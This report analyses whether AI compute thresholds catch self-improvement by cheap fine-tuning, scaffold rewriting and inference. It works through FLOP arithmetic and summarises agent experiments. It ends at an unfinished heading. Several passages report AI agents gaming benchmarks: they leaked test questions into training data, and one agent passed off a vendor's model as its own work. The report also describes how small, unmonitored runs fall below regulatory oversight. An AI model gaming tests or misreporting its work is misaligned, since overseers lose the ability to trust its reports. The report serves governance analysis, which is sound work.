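# Training-compute thresholds and self-improvement through fine-tuning, scaffolds and inference

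## How compute thresholds work and where an existing model can be improved

A compute threshold is a number of arithmetic operations written into a law. A developer that uses more operations than that to train an artificial intelligence model takes on legal duties, such as notifying a regulator or testing the model for dangerous abilities. The European Union set its threshold at 10^25 operations. The United States set its own at 10^26 in an executive order that has since been revoked. Lawmakers chose this measure because the models trained with the most computation have tended to be the most capable.

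That reasoning assumes that a model gets its abilities from one large and expensive training run. But people can also improve an existing model by training it a little further, writing better software around it, or letting it compute for longer on each task. An AI system can do part of this work itself. In this report, "self-improvement" means a loop in which an AI system proposes, makes or selects changes to its own weights, its surrounding software or its successor. Whether a compute threshold can catch such a loop depends largely on the amounts of compute involved, so those come first.

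### Weights, tokens and operations

A language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn an input text into a prediction of what comes next. It processes and produces text as tokens, which are pieces about the size of a short word. Pre-training is the long first run over trillions of tokens, which adjusts the weights to improve the predictions. Fine-tuning is further training of existing weights on far less material, either by imitating examples or by reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. Inference is running the finished model with its weights fixed. A scaffold is the software around the model (prompts, tools, memory, control loops) that turns it into an agent that can work through a task in many steps. A model is open-weight when its developer publishes the weights, so that anyone can download, run and modify them.

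A FLOP is one floating-point operation, such as multiplying two decimal numbers. A FLOP count measures the total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a chip's speed. Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues, in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, compare the total to the distance a car has travelled and the rate to the car's speed. An Nvidia A100, an AI chip rated at 312 trillion operations per second, performs 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at that rate for a week (Heim and Koessler, *Training Compute Thresholds*, 2024).

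Two estimates are enough for most purposes. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, start from the forward pass, in which the model processes one token at a cost of roughly two operations per parameter. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much again. That makes six operations per parameter per token:

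training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

inference compute ≈ 2 × parameters × tokens processed

The formula counts only active parameters, because some models use just a fraction of their weights to process each token. It also leaves out some computation that grows with the length of the text, but the error is usually small. For Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight Meta model with 405 billion parameters, Erben and colleagues get 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP from the formula and 4.06 × 10^25 from a detailed count.

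### Model M and what it costs to change it

Take an invented open-weight model, Model M, with 40 billion active parameters and 15 trillion training tokens. Its training compute is

6 × (4 × 10^10) × (1.5 × 10^13) = 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

Suppose someone downloads Model M and fine-tunes it on a billion tokens. The same formula gives 2.4 × 10^20 FLOP, one fifteen-thousandth of the original training compute. An Nvidia H100, a newer chip than the A100, peaks at about 10^15 FLOP per second in the usual number format. Erben and colleagues report that training typically achieves 20 to 60 per cent of the peak. At 40 per cent, the fine-tuning takes about 167 GPU-hours, or under a day on a machine with eight H100s. At the same rate, the original training would have taken 2.5 million GPU-hours.

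Heim and Koessler assumed a rent of $1.80 per H100-hour in 2024, which they called rather optimistic. At that price the round costs about $300, or between $200 and $600 over the range of utilisation. Rents vary, but tripling the price only raises the central estimate to about $900.

If Model M generates a trillion tokens, inference uses 2 × (4 × 10^10) × 10^12 = 8 × 10^22 FLOP. This is as much compute as 333 of those fine-tuning rounds, but only one forty-fifth of the original training compute.

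Real figures show the same kind of gap as the invented numbers. Erben and colleagues estimate that one round of preference tuning (training a model towards the better of two answers) for AllenAI's Tülu 405B took roughly 5 × 10^20 FLOP, about five orders of magnitude less than training the original model. Developers' own fine-tuning can use much more compute. Heim and Koessler report that it usually takes around 1 per cent of pre-training compute, and about 14 per cent in the largest case they knew of, excluding one small robotics model. In 2025 Erben and colleagues cited DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, which used approximately 20 per cent of its compute budget for post-training. The claim that fine-tuning is cheap therefore applies to what someone who downloads a model can do with a few hundred dollars, not to all further training.

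Someone who downloads Model M can improve it by changing its weights, rewriting its scaffold or using more compute at inference. The weights can be changed by fine-tuning or by distillation, which means training Model M on the outputs of another model. This adds training compute, but raising the running total from 3.6 × 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP would take about 26,700 rounds of a billion tokens each. Rewriting the scaffold adds no training compute. Neither does inference-time search, in which the model reasons for longer or makes many attempts and keeps the best. However, *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) points out that such search may give a model below a threshold the capabilities of models above it.

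A self-improvement loop can combine all of these. Suppose Model M writes solutions to programming problems, and a test program keeps only those that pass, which become the next billion tokens of fine-tuning data. If one token in ten is kept, the model has to generate ten billion tokens. That takes 8 × 10^20 FLOP, more than three times the compute used in the fine-tuning that follows. Most of the loop's computation is therefore inference, and whether any of it counts toward the training total depends on how a given law defines that total.

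### What happens at the line

A model that crosses a threshold is still legal, but in the European Union it is presumed to have "high impact capabilities", meaning that it matches or exceeds the most advanced models, and so to pose systemic risk. The provider must then notify the European Commission, evaluate the model, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft and attack. The provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite crossing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

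The US threshold came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. Pistillo and colleagues call it the first compute threshold put into practice. Companies training models with more than 10^26 operations had to tell the government about their plans, how they protected the weights, and the results of red-teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. A lower threshold of 10^23 applied to models trained mainly on biological sequence data. As of July 2024, Heim and Koessler knew of no model officially reported to exceed the general threshold. President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, but California and New York have since written the 10^26 threshold into state law.

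Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, lists the status of both instruments and finds that neither attaches any duty to inference.

| Instrument | Line | Effect of crossing it | Status | Model M's share of the line |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Presumption of systemic risk, with duties for the provider | In force | 36% |
| US Executive Order 14110 | 10^26 operations | Reports to the federal government | Revoked January 2025 | 3.6% |

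So far, thresholds that prohibit training exist only in proposals for international treaties. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight of these. Four would ban training above a set amount of compute, ranging from 10^24 to 10^27 FLOP. Model M would be unlawful under the strictest of the four, which would also separately ban post-training above 10^23 FLOP, about four hundred times the compute used in one of Model M's fine-tuning rounds.

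### The case for counting operations

Heim and Koessler defend thresholds as a first filter. They start from the scaling laws, the observed pattern that a model's prediction error falls as training compute rises. Lower error tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability with greater potential for harm. They concede that these links are loose, which makes compute "a very crude proxy for risk". But a regulator can use it early, because a developer can calculate the figure from the planned model size and data before training begins, when there is no model to test. Cloud companies can check the hardware use without seeing trade secrets. Compute also tracks the cost of training. On the same optimistic chip rent, a run of 10^25 operations costs about $7 million and one of 10^26 about $70 million, so the duties fall on firms that can afford them. Capability tests come afterwards and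 are used to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Erben and colleagues, including Heim, adopt most of this argument but narrow the goal. They think a threshold should pick out the ten to twenty most advanced models, and they recommend raising the European threshold to 10^26 FLOP because the present one would cover too many older systems. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gives them some support, with a median forecast of 165 models above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028. Covering too many models may not matter much for registration and reporting duties, since, as *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues, a mistake usually means that some company does more paperwork than the regulator intended. It matters more for heavier duties, but raising the threshold would leave Model M further below it.

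Outsiders may be able to check a developer's compute count, but this is not yet common practice. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that regulators rely on figures reported by developers and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Erben and colleagues suggest comparing an estimate based on the model's size and data with one based on chip-hours, and obtaining records from cloud providers, but they note that about 75 per cent of data centres lie outside Europe.

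Nearly all these advantages apply to the original training run. A run that costs millions of dollars takes weeks of planning and a large cluster that a cloud company can recognise, while a job of 167 GPU-hours needs neither. Heim and Koessler also argue that thresholds are hard to evade, because a developer who uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. That holds for someone who trains from scratch, but someone who downloads Model M starts with a model that has already been trained with 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP at somebody else's expense.

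### Hooker's objection

Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, argues that the relation between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, and that no government has justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over some other number. She points to small models that beat large ones. Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B with 4.5 per cent of its parameters. She credits better data, better training methods and techniques applied after training, including extra computation at inference. She proposes a threshold that moves with each year's models, and an index that combines several measures instead of relying on compute alone. A policy primer based on her essay, Cohere's *The Limits of Thresholds* (2024), adds that risk depends on use, just as the same wattage is harmless in a refrigerator and dangerous in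 a dangling live wire.

The examples are weaker evidence than they seem, because they rank models by parameter count, which is only one factor in the compute formula. A small model trained on many tokens can use as much compute as a large one trained on few. The examples also compare newer models with older ones, so they show that methods improve, which Heim and Koessler accept. Among models built at the same time with similar methods, more compute may still predict more capability, and a filter for identifying frontier models needs little more than that. Erben and colleagues give Hooker a similar answer, and add that the Commission's power to designate models below the threshold covers the exceptions.

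Hooker's point is stronger for an existing model, though, and her critics come close to granting it. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that enhancements after pre-training can be equivalent to a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Even the lower figure would put Model M on a par with a model trained on 1.8 × 10^25 FLOP, above the European threshold. They suggest setting thresholds with a safety margin of an order of magnitude or so, but doubt that such enhancements let a model skip whole generations. Erben and colleagues go further and say that compute thresholds would fail altogether if organisations stopped training new base models and kept improving old ones through post-training that uses little compute. In 2025 they saw no sign of this, and pointed to the continued growth of training compute. That growth is evidence about the largest developers, but not about what people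 are doing with models they have downloaded.

### Three questions about any rule

To say that a rule "catches" self-improvement can mean several things, and it helps to put the questions one at a time.

Model M is below both thresholds, so the rule does not cover the original model. Llama 3.1 405B, by contrast, was trained with 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP and exceeds the European threshold before anyone modifies it.

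Whether a compute threshold covers a modified model depends on which training the law counts. If only the new training counts, fine-tuning on a billion tokens will fall far below a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. If the original training counts too, even a lightly fine-tuned copy of Llama 3.1 405B exceeds the threshold, while a fine-tuned Model M stays below it, regardless of what the two models can do. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, because models are fine-tuned many times, often by other parties, and measuring each version again would burden many people for a small correction. Cohere doubts that anyone can measure the total accurately once several parties have worked on an open model.

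A compute threshold may not cover the person who runs the improvement loop. The developer of an open-weight model may owe duties for the original but be unable to see what happens to copies of it. Depending on the statute, a person who spends $300 on fine-tuning may owe nothing or may become a provider with their own duties. Someone who only rewrites the scaffold has not trained a model.

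## What self-improvement by fine-tuning costs and gains

In a fine-tuning loop, the model first attempts a set of problems. A checker scores the attempts. The checker may be a program that runs the code or compares the final number, or a language model acting as judge. The training software then updates the weights, using the good attempts as training data or the scores as rewards, and the updated model makes the next attempts.

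Only the update is training in the strict sense. For a model with N active parameters and a checker that keeps a share *a* of the generated tokens, the formulas for inference and training compute put the cost of each token that reaches training at

(2/a + 6) × N operations.

In the earlier example, Model M kept one token in ten, so each kept token took 26N operations, 23 per cent of them for training. A round of a billion kept tokens therefore takes 1.04 × 10^21 FLOP. If the checker keeps one token in four, each kept token takes 14N operations and the training share rises to 43 per cent. Using a program as the checker adds almost no compute, but a judge as large as Model M that reads every attempt would double the inference compute.

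Reinforcement learning divides compute differently between generation and training. In group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a common method, the model answers each problem several times. The algorithm compares each answer's reward with the group's average and shifts the weights towards the better answers. Nearly every generated token is used in an update, so the simplest version takes about 8N FLOP per token, three quarters of it for training. A rule that counts only weight updates would therefore include most of the compute in a GRPO loop, but less than a quarter of the compute in a loop that discards nine in ten attempts. The EU AI Act may avoid this problem because one of its recitals, which Heim and Koessler quote, lists synthetic data generation among the activities that count.

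### One campaign and its bill

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Athanor*, ran a large version of such a loop and recorded how the GPU time was used. They gave four copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 eight GPUs each and a single goal, to raise the test score of Qwen3-4B-Base as far as possible. Qwen3-4B-Base is an open-weight model with four billion parameters that has only been pre-trained. The agents could use public datasets and the outputs of models they had trained themselves, but they could not call a stronger model for answers and received no research advice.

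In 104 hours, the agents raised their model's average score on six tasks from 15.9 to 67.3. The vendor's own version, fine-tuned to follow instructions, scores 66.5. On a second set of tests, which the agents did not know existed, their model's score rose from 9.2 to 48.2, against 47.9 for the vendor's model. Both differences from the vendor's model are within the margin of error. The agents' model scores much lower on logic puzzles (63.0 against 79.5) but offsets this with a higher score on tasks that take many steps in a simulated household (95.6 against 81.8).

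The stages contributed very different amounts. Fine-tuning on public examples of step-by-step reasoning gave a score of 49.7 under the test settings used during the campaign. GRPO raised the best score to 61.7. The agents then averaged the weights of several of their models and extrapolated from the result, which gave 65.5. Finally, they sampled four answers per problem and fine-tuned on the shortest correct one, which gave 66.1. These scores come from different agents' models, so the differences between them only roughly indicate what each method added.

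Still, these results show which gains came from self-improvement. Stronger models had written much of the public data used in the first stage, so that gain came largely from indirect distillation. GRPO, in which the model learns from its own scored attempts, coincided with a gain of 12 points. The model also learns from its own scored attempts in the last stage, but the 0.6-point gain there is smaller than the standard error. Weight averaging coincided with a gain of almost four points and takes only a few operations per parameter, perhaps 10^11 FLOP for a model of this size. It would add very little to a training-compute count, although the count would include the training of the models that were averaged.

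The jobs used 3,086 GPU-hours. If each GPU peaks at 10^15 FLOP per second, like an H100, the campaign used at most 1.1 × 10^22 FLOP, and about 4.4 × 10^21 at 40 per cent utilisation. Training jobs took 54 per cent of the available GPU time, separate sampling 17 per cent and evaluation 22 per cent. Most of the training time went to GRPO jobs, which also generate their own attempts, so weight updates took less than 54 per cent.

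The GPU time cost about $10,800 at rental prices, and the agents' inference cost another $1,074. Nobody outside Anthropic can convert the inference cost into operations, because the company does not publish the size of its model.

Model M has ten times as many active parameters, so the same campaign, with the same number of tokens, would take up to 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, or 3 per cent of its original training compute. That is about the threshold above which the strictest treaty proposal would ban post-training, and at realistic utilisation the campaign would fall below it.

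### What ten GPU-hours can do

Much smaller runs also produce gains. *PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) gave an agent ten hours on one H100 to improve a base model of at most four billion parameters on one benchmark, and repeated this for four base models and seven benchmarks. A run costs up to $30 in GPU rent and uses at most 3.6 × 10^19 FLOP. In March 2026 the best agent, Claude Opus 4.6, raised the weighted average from 7.5 to 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the vendors' instruct models. Agents did better on narrow targets. One trained Google's Gemma-3-4B to 89 per cent on function calling, where the model has to write a correct command for a piece of software. Google's instruct version reached 67 per cent.

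By November, *TrainExplorer* (2026) had raised the average to 39.0 with the same allowance of ten hours on one GPU. The system gives the model GLM-5.2 a library of more than 300 research papers on training methods and has it change one component of the training pipeline at a time. The same model reached 31.7 in an ordinary coding tool. *AutoTrainess* (Yu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) had earlier raised the score of DeepSeek-V4-Flash from 12.1 to 19.6 by giving it structured tools for planning, training and keeping records. The best gain over the base models doubled in eight months, from 15.7 points to 31.5, while the GPU time per run stayed the same. The difference came from better agents and better tools, which a count of training operations doesn't measure.

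Using more GPU-hours does not reliably produce a better model. In *RSI Arena*, Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave ten AI agents up to 1,000 GPU-hours each to turn a 30-billion-parameter NVIDIA base model (about three billion active per token) into a general assistant. The agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did best, closing a median of 76 per cent of the gap between the base model and NVIDIA's instruct version over twelve benchmarks. Gemini 3.8 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash both closed 41 per cent, but Gemini stopped after 19 GPU-hours while DeepSeek used 999. Across the ten agents, the correlation between GPU-hours and benchmark progress was −0.01. The sample is small and the agents differed in skill, so more compute could still help any one of them. But when the people or agents running fine-tuning jobs differ this much in skill, the size of a job is a poor predictor of its result.

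In the same experiment, nineteen GPU-hours were enough to produce a model that was more useful both in general and for harm. Huang and colleagues did not mention safety in the instructions. On StrongREJECT, a test of how much useful help a model gives with harmful requests, the Gemini-trained model scored 43.6 and the base model 16.9. The Gemini-trained model refused 54 per cent of the requests, while NVIDIA's instruct model refused 99 per cent.

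The table compares these runs with a 10^23 FLOP limit and the two legal thresholds. The FLOP figures are upper bounds that assume H100-class chips running at full speed, and they exclude the base models' original training.

| Run | GPU-hours | FLOP, at most | Runs to use 10^23 | Runs to use 10^25 | Runs to use 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PostTrainBench, one run | 10 | 3.6 × 10^19 | 2,800 | 280,000 | 2.8 million |
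| RSI Arena, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 19 | 6.8 × 10^19 | 1,500 | 150,000 | 1.5 million |
| RSI Arena, GPT-6 Astra | 761 | 2.7 × 10^21 | 37 | 3,700 | 37,000 |
| Athanor, whole campaign | 3,086 | 1.1 × 10^22 | 9 | 900 | 9,000 |

In most of this experiment, a strong model trains a much weaker one, and Zhou and colleagues accept that this is a weaker form of self-improvement. The GRPO and sampling stages are full self-improvement loops, but Claude designed them, and the finished four-billion-parameter model could not take over Claude's job. To improve itself without outside help, Model M would have to be good enough to do the research.

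In early 2026 that seemed a serious obstacle. Rank and colleagues found that GLM-4.7, running in a general-purpose coding tool, produced models no better than the base models it started with. *TrainExplorer* reports a score of 33.4 for the same model when it works inside ANDES, a system with a purpose-built tool for generating training data. In RSI Arena, the open-weight models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 closed 52 and 35 per cent of the gap, respectively. So a downloaded model can now act as the improver too, although it is still far larger than the model it improves.

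### Where the loops flatten

The Athanor campaign reached a score of about 50 after $1,100 and about 60 after $2,400. The last six points cost about $8,000. The cost per point rose from about $32 early on to about $1,300 at the end. PostTrainBench also shows diminishing returns, on a smaller scale. One hour of work brings the average to 10–12 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.5 stopped improving after about five hours. Rank and colleagues also tried 20-hour runs but gave them up because the agents often quit before the tenth hour.

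One reason for this is how GRPO calculates its updates. If the answers to a problem are all right or all wrong, every reward equals the group's average and the problem provides no training signal. Only problems the model sometimes solves are useful, and as training continues the model learns to solve them every time, so someone has to keep supplying harder ones with reliable answers.

The clearest limit Zhou and colleagues observed was a shortage of ideas. All four agents built on the same public dataset within the first hour, and they dropped the alternatives they tried later. They were good at spotting answers that were too long or in the wrong format but rarely checked whether the answers were correct. Some of the apparent progress was also luck, because choosing the best result from many noisy tests favours lucky ones. When the agents retested 23 of their best models, 19 averaged lower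 than their original scores. The original scores were too high by only 0.4 points on average, but the last stage of the campaign had gained only 0.6.

A second round in RSI Arena tested whether human feedback would restart progress. Each agent received three more days, up to 500 GPU-hours and the votes people had cast on its model's answers. Median benchmark progress rose by only two points of the gap. One model lost 18 points, mostly because many of its answers no longer ended in the format the scoring software could read. Human ratings improved more. Eight of the ten models moved closer to NVIDIA's instruct model on this measure, even after Huang and colleagues adjusted for length and formatting. The flattening therefore depends partly on the measure, and a loop that has stopped improving at mathematics may still be improving at something else.

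Some gains are false. Rank and colleagues audited the runs with a judge model, which raised 23 flags for contamination, meaning that test questions had entered the training data. Claude Opus 4.6, the best performer, received 12 of the flags in 84 runs. Another agent submitted the vendor's finished instruct model as its own work. The result on the hidden test in Athanor is therefore more convincing evidence of real improvement than a high score on a benchmark where the agent was told to raise its score.

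### New ability, or old ability brought out?

Some have long argued that fine-tuning creates little and mainly brings out what a model can already do. If so, dangerous abilities come from the original training run, and a regulator who has examined the original model has less reason to worry about cheap fine-tuned copies. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, say it is generally accepted that fine-tuning usually adjusts general capabilities without significantly increasing them. They cite studies of models' internals from 2023 and 2024, which found that fine-tuning mostly strengthens existing mechanisms.

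PostTrainBench provides a rough test of what base models can do before fine-tuning. They score badly partly because they do not answer in the required format, so Rank and colleagues also tested them with a few worked examples in the prompt. Because this involves no training, any improvement comes from abilities the models already had.

| Task | Base model | Base model with examples | Claude Opus 4.6 (March) | TrainExplorer (November) | Vendors' instruct models |
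|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 20.4 | 45.0 | 41.0 | 78.5 | 87.0 |
| Competition mathematics (AIME 2025) | 1.7 | 5.1 | 5.0 | 11.4 | 29.2 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 12.8 | 31.5 | 24.7 | 59.0 | 71.5 |
| Graduate science (GPQA) | 8.5 | 22.6 | 25.5 | 31.8 | 36.2 |
| Function calling (BFCL) | 1.5 | 1.7 | 75.9 | 92.0 | 85.0 |
| Weighted average of all seven | 7.5 | 18.1 | 23.2 | 39.0 | 51.1 |

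The March results fit the sceptical view rather well. Examples in the prompt recover two thirds of the average gain, and on programming and both kinds of mathematics they match or beat ten hours of training. Function calling is the exception. Rank and colleagues expected scores up to about 30 per cent to be relatively easy because an agent can reach them by teaching a model to follow instructions and format its answers.

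The November results are harder to explain that way. The examples now account for only a third of the average gain, and TrainExplorer's models score far above the prompted base models on school mathematics and programming. However, a handful of examples is a weak form of elicitation. A better test, pass@k, gives the base model k attempts at each problem and counts the problem as solved if any attempt succeeds. If the base model with a hundred attempts solves every problem that the fine-tuned model solves with one, training has made success more frequent without extending the range of problems the model can solve. The table's mathematics and programming scores are based on one answer per question, so they can't show whether training extended that range.

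The design of the loop partly supports the sceptics, because within a single round, filtering can only keep, and a reward can only reinforce, correct answers that the model has already produced. After an update, however, the model makes different attempts, and a solution that almost never appeared before may now appear often enough for the checker to find it. After several rounds, the model might reach answers that the original would practically never have given. The training data can also come from other models. When the Athanor agents fine-tuned Qwen3-4B-Base on reasoning that stronger models had written, the small model could pick up methods that were not in its own pre-training.

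The distinction matters less to a regulator than the dispute suggests. A model that can plan a cyberattack once in a thousand attempts and a model that does it every time may nominally have the same abilities, but the second is much more dangerous because its user does not have to find the one good plan in a thousand. Elicitation matters more for the timing of a test. If the developer's evaluation brings out everything that a loop that uses little compute could later bring out, it also covers many of the derivative models.

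### Turning the gain into compute

Applying a threshold measured in operations requires a way to compare the gain from better training with the gain from a bigger training run. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, proposed a measure called the compute-equivalent gain. If a model trained with C operations scores 60 after an enhancement, and a model of the same kind would need 5C operations to score 60 without it, the compute-equivalent gain is 5. They surveyed tool use, prompting, scaffolding, selection among several solutions and data generation. The five- to twentyfold range that Heim and Koessler cite comes partly from this survey.

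On this measure, Model M would need a gain of only 2.8 to match a model at the European threshold. To match one at 10^26, it would need a gain of about 28, which is more than the twentyfold figure.

These factors are nearly three years old, and Davidson and colleagues derived them without running their own experiments. Pistillo and Villalobos similarly object that estimates of compute savings in general rest on experiments that were not designed to measure them. Each factor is also specific to the task on which it was measured. A tool that improves arithmetic as much as a twentyfold increase in training compute may not help with biology at all, and two fivefold gains do not necessarily combine into a twenty-fivefold gain.

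The newer agent experiments report benchmark scores instead, and many of these cannot be usefully converted into compute-equivalent gains. In function calling, for example, the base models score 1.5 per cent because they do not write the command in the required format, and a much larger base model might fail in the same way. If no realistic amount of extra pre-training would raise their score to 92 per cent, the compute-equivalent gain is enormous, but it mostly reflects learning that format.

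Pistillo and Villalobos estimate a much smaller gain in general performance. They find a statistically significant improvement of about 2 per cent once fine-tuning reaches 14.4 per cent of the original training compute, and on this basis they propose counting fine-tuning above 15 per cent. For Model M, 14.4 per cent is 5.2 × 10^23 FLOP, or 2,160 rounds of a billion tokens. The two estimates are compatible if fine-tuning with little compute produces large gains on chosen tasks and small gains in general performance. Athanor's results fit this explanation less well, since its agents improved six different abilities at once and the improvement carried over to hidden tests. But the agents started from a raw base model, which has the most room to improve. People who download Model M may well start from a version its developer has already fine-tuned, and can expect smaller gains.

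### How many rounds to the threshold

Model M would need about 26,700 rounds of a billion tokens each to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP, which would cost $8 million at $300 a round. Reaching 10^26 FLOP would take about 402,000 rounds and $120 million. A single machine with eight H100s would need about 64 years to reach the European threshold. If the law also counts the generated attempts, of which the checker keeps one in ten, Model M would reach the two thresholds after about 6,200 and 93,000 rounds. None of the experiments above came anywhere near these totals, and their returns had dropped sharply after a few thousand GPU-hours.

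Frontier laboratories run reinforcement learning with larger models, longer attempts and many more problems. If Model M's developer had used a fifth of its total compute for post-training, as DeepSeek did for R1, that fifth would be 9 × 10^23 FLOP, or about 80 Athanor campaigns. With the same division, a laboratory using 10^26 FLOP in total would use 2 × 10^25 for post-training, which alone is twice the European threshold.

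## What scaffold rewriting changes without any training

A scaffold is code, so a model that can write code can also rewrite the scaffold it runs in. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes an agent as a pair (θ, Σ), where θ is the model's weights and Σ is the scaffold. After t rounds of rewriting, the agent is (θ, Σ_t), with the same weights as before. If Model M goes through a thousand such rounds, its training compute is still 3.6 × 10^24 FLOP.

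Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Goedel Machines* (2003) described a program that may rewrite any part of itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. Nobody can prove in advance that a new tool will help a language model, so current self-rewriting systems make the change and measure the result.

### How the loop works

*Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu et al., 2025) starts with a simple coding agent built from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, an Anthropic model whose weights are not public, and two tools, a command line and a file editor that can only show or overwrite whole files. In each iteration, the software picks an agent from an archive of earlier versions. A second model, OpenAI's o1, reads the log of a task that this agent failed and suggests one general improvement. The agent writes the improvement into a copy of its own code, and the software runs the copy on the benchmark.

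```
archive = the first agent, with its benchmark score
repeat 80 times:
    parent = pick an agent from the archive
    idea   = one improvement, based on a task the parent failed
    child  = copy of the parent's code, rewritten by the parent
    score  = the child's benchmark result
    if the child can still edit code: add it to the archive
return the agent with the best score

# every agent uses the same weights
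# training compute added: 0 FLOP
```

The choice of parent depends on two numbers. An agent that solves a share α of the tasks and already has n working children gets the weight

w = 1 / (1 + e^(−10(α − 0.5))) × 1 / (1 + n),

and its chance of selection is proportional to w. An agent that solves half the tasks has a weight of 0.5 with no children and 0.1 with four. An agent that solves a fifth of them has a weight of about 0.05, so the loop still returns to weak agents now and then. This proved useful, because the line that led to the best agent included two versions that scored worse than their parents.

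Most of the changes are ones a competent programmer might make. One let the editor replace a single passage instead of the whole file. Another checked that a solution altered more than the test files. The loop also produced agents that make several attempts at a task and ask a model to choose the best, which is inference-time search written into the scaffold. Many changes failed, and only 51 per cent of the new agents could still edit code.

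### From a rented model to a downloaded one

After 80 iterations, the share of tasks solved on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems from GitHub, had risen from 20 to 50 per cent. The run took about two weeks and cost about $22,000. OpenAI released this benchmark in 2024 and withdrew it as a measure of coding ability in February 2026, after finding faulty tests and signs that models had been trained on some of the problems. Its scores are therefore weak evidence of how good an agent is today. But the gap between two scaffolds that run the same model on the same tasks is still some evidence of how the scaffolds compare.

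Zhang and colleagues also ran reduced versions of the system, which help to separate self-improvement from ordinary trial and error. One version reached 39.0 per cent with the first agent doing all the editing, as in Automated Design of Agentic Systems (ADAS), an earlier method in which a fixed agent designs others. Another, which imitated the Self-Improving Coding Agent (SICA) by always picking the best agent as the parent, reached 39.7. A third kept only the latest agent and reached 23.0. So 19 of the 30 points could be gained without any agent improving its own ability to edit. The other 11 are less certain, because the full run cost more than twice as much as the one with a fixed editor, and Zhang and colleagues report repeated runs only for the full system on another benchmark.

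*Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) gives SICA's own result as a rise from 17 to 53 per cent on a random subset of SWE-bench Verified. The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), from 2023, revises the program that generates solutions according to how well those solutions score. The Huxley-Gödel Machine keeps the archive but judges a parent by how well its descendants do, since a mediocre agent may have excellent descendants. It reached 56.7 per cent on 60 SWE-bench Verified tasks, using a different model from the one Zhang and colleagues used.

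The experiments closest to Model M's situation use Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open-weight model with 35 billion parameters, of which about three billion are active. In *Mendel Gödel Machine*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) reran the Huxley-Gödel Machine on this model, then ran their own system on it. Their system adds comparisons to the loop. The editing agent looks at its failures on several tasks together, or at how an agent from another line handled the same task, which leaves it fewer possible causes to consider. Each run produced 24 new agents and used eight H100s. The table also includes the Darwin Gödel Machine's results and prices GPU time at the earlier $1.80 an hour.

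| System | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | Time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Claude 3.5 Sonnet (closed) | SWE-bench Verified, up to 200 tasks | 20.0 | 50.0 | 2 weeks | $22,000 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | o3-mini, edited by Claude (both closed) | Polyglot, all 225 tasks | 14.2 | 30.7 | – | – |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 73.3 | 93 hours | $1,340 |
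| Huxley-Gödel Machine, rerun | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 77.9 | 44 hours | $640 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | SWE-bench Verified, 60 tasks | 68.3 | 78.3 | 96 hours | $1,380 |
| Mendel Gödel Machine | Qwen3.6-35B-A3B (open) | Polyglot, 60 tasks | 50.8 | 93.2 | 40 hours | $580 |

The largest gain in the table came from a $580 run on a small open model, measured on Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in six languages. All of the run's GPU time went to inference. No model provider has a record of the run, because the model runs on hardware that the user controls.

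Liu and colleagues report that the result puts Qwen ahead of OpenAI's GPT-5, a far larger model. But they took GPT-5's score from a public leaderboard, where it did not have the evolved scaffold. When they put DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a stronger model than Qwen, into the same scaffold, it scored 96.9 per cent on the full set. Scaffold rewriting can lift a small model past a large one without it, which is a problem for a rule that ranks models by training compute. But the small model might not stay ahead if both had the scaffold.

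Other systems leave less of the loop fixed than Zhang and colleagues' system does. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Gödel Agent, which predates the Darwin Gödel Machine, and the later Hyperagents also let the agent rewrite the procedure for making modifications. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes Live-SWE-Agent, which changes its own tools while it works on a task. This leaves no separate improvement run for a developer to report or a regulator to inspect.

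### AlphaEvolve and the way back into the weights

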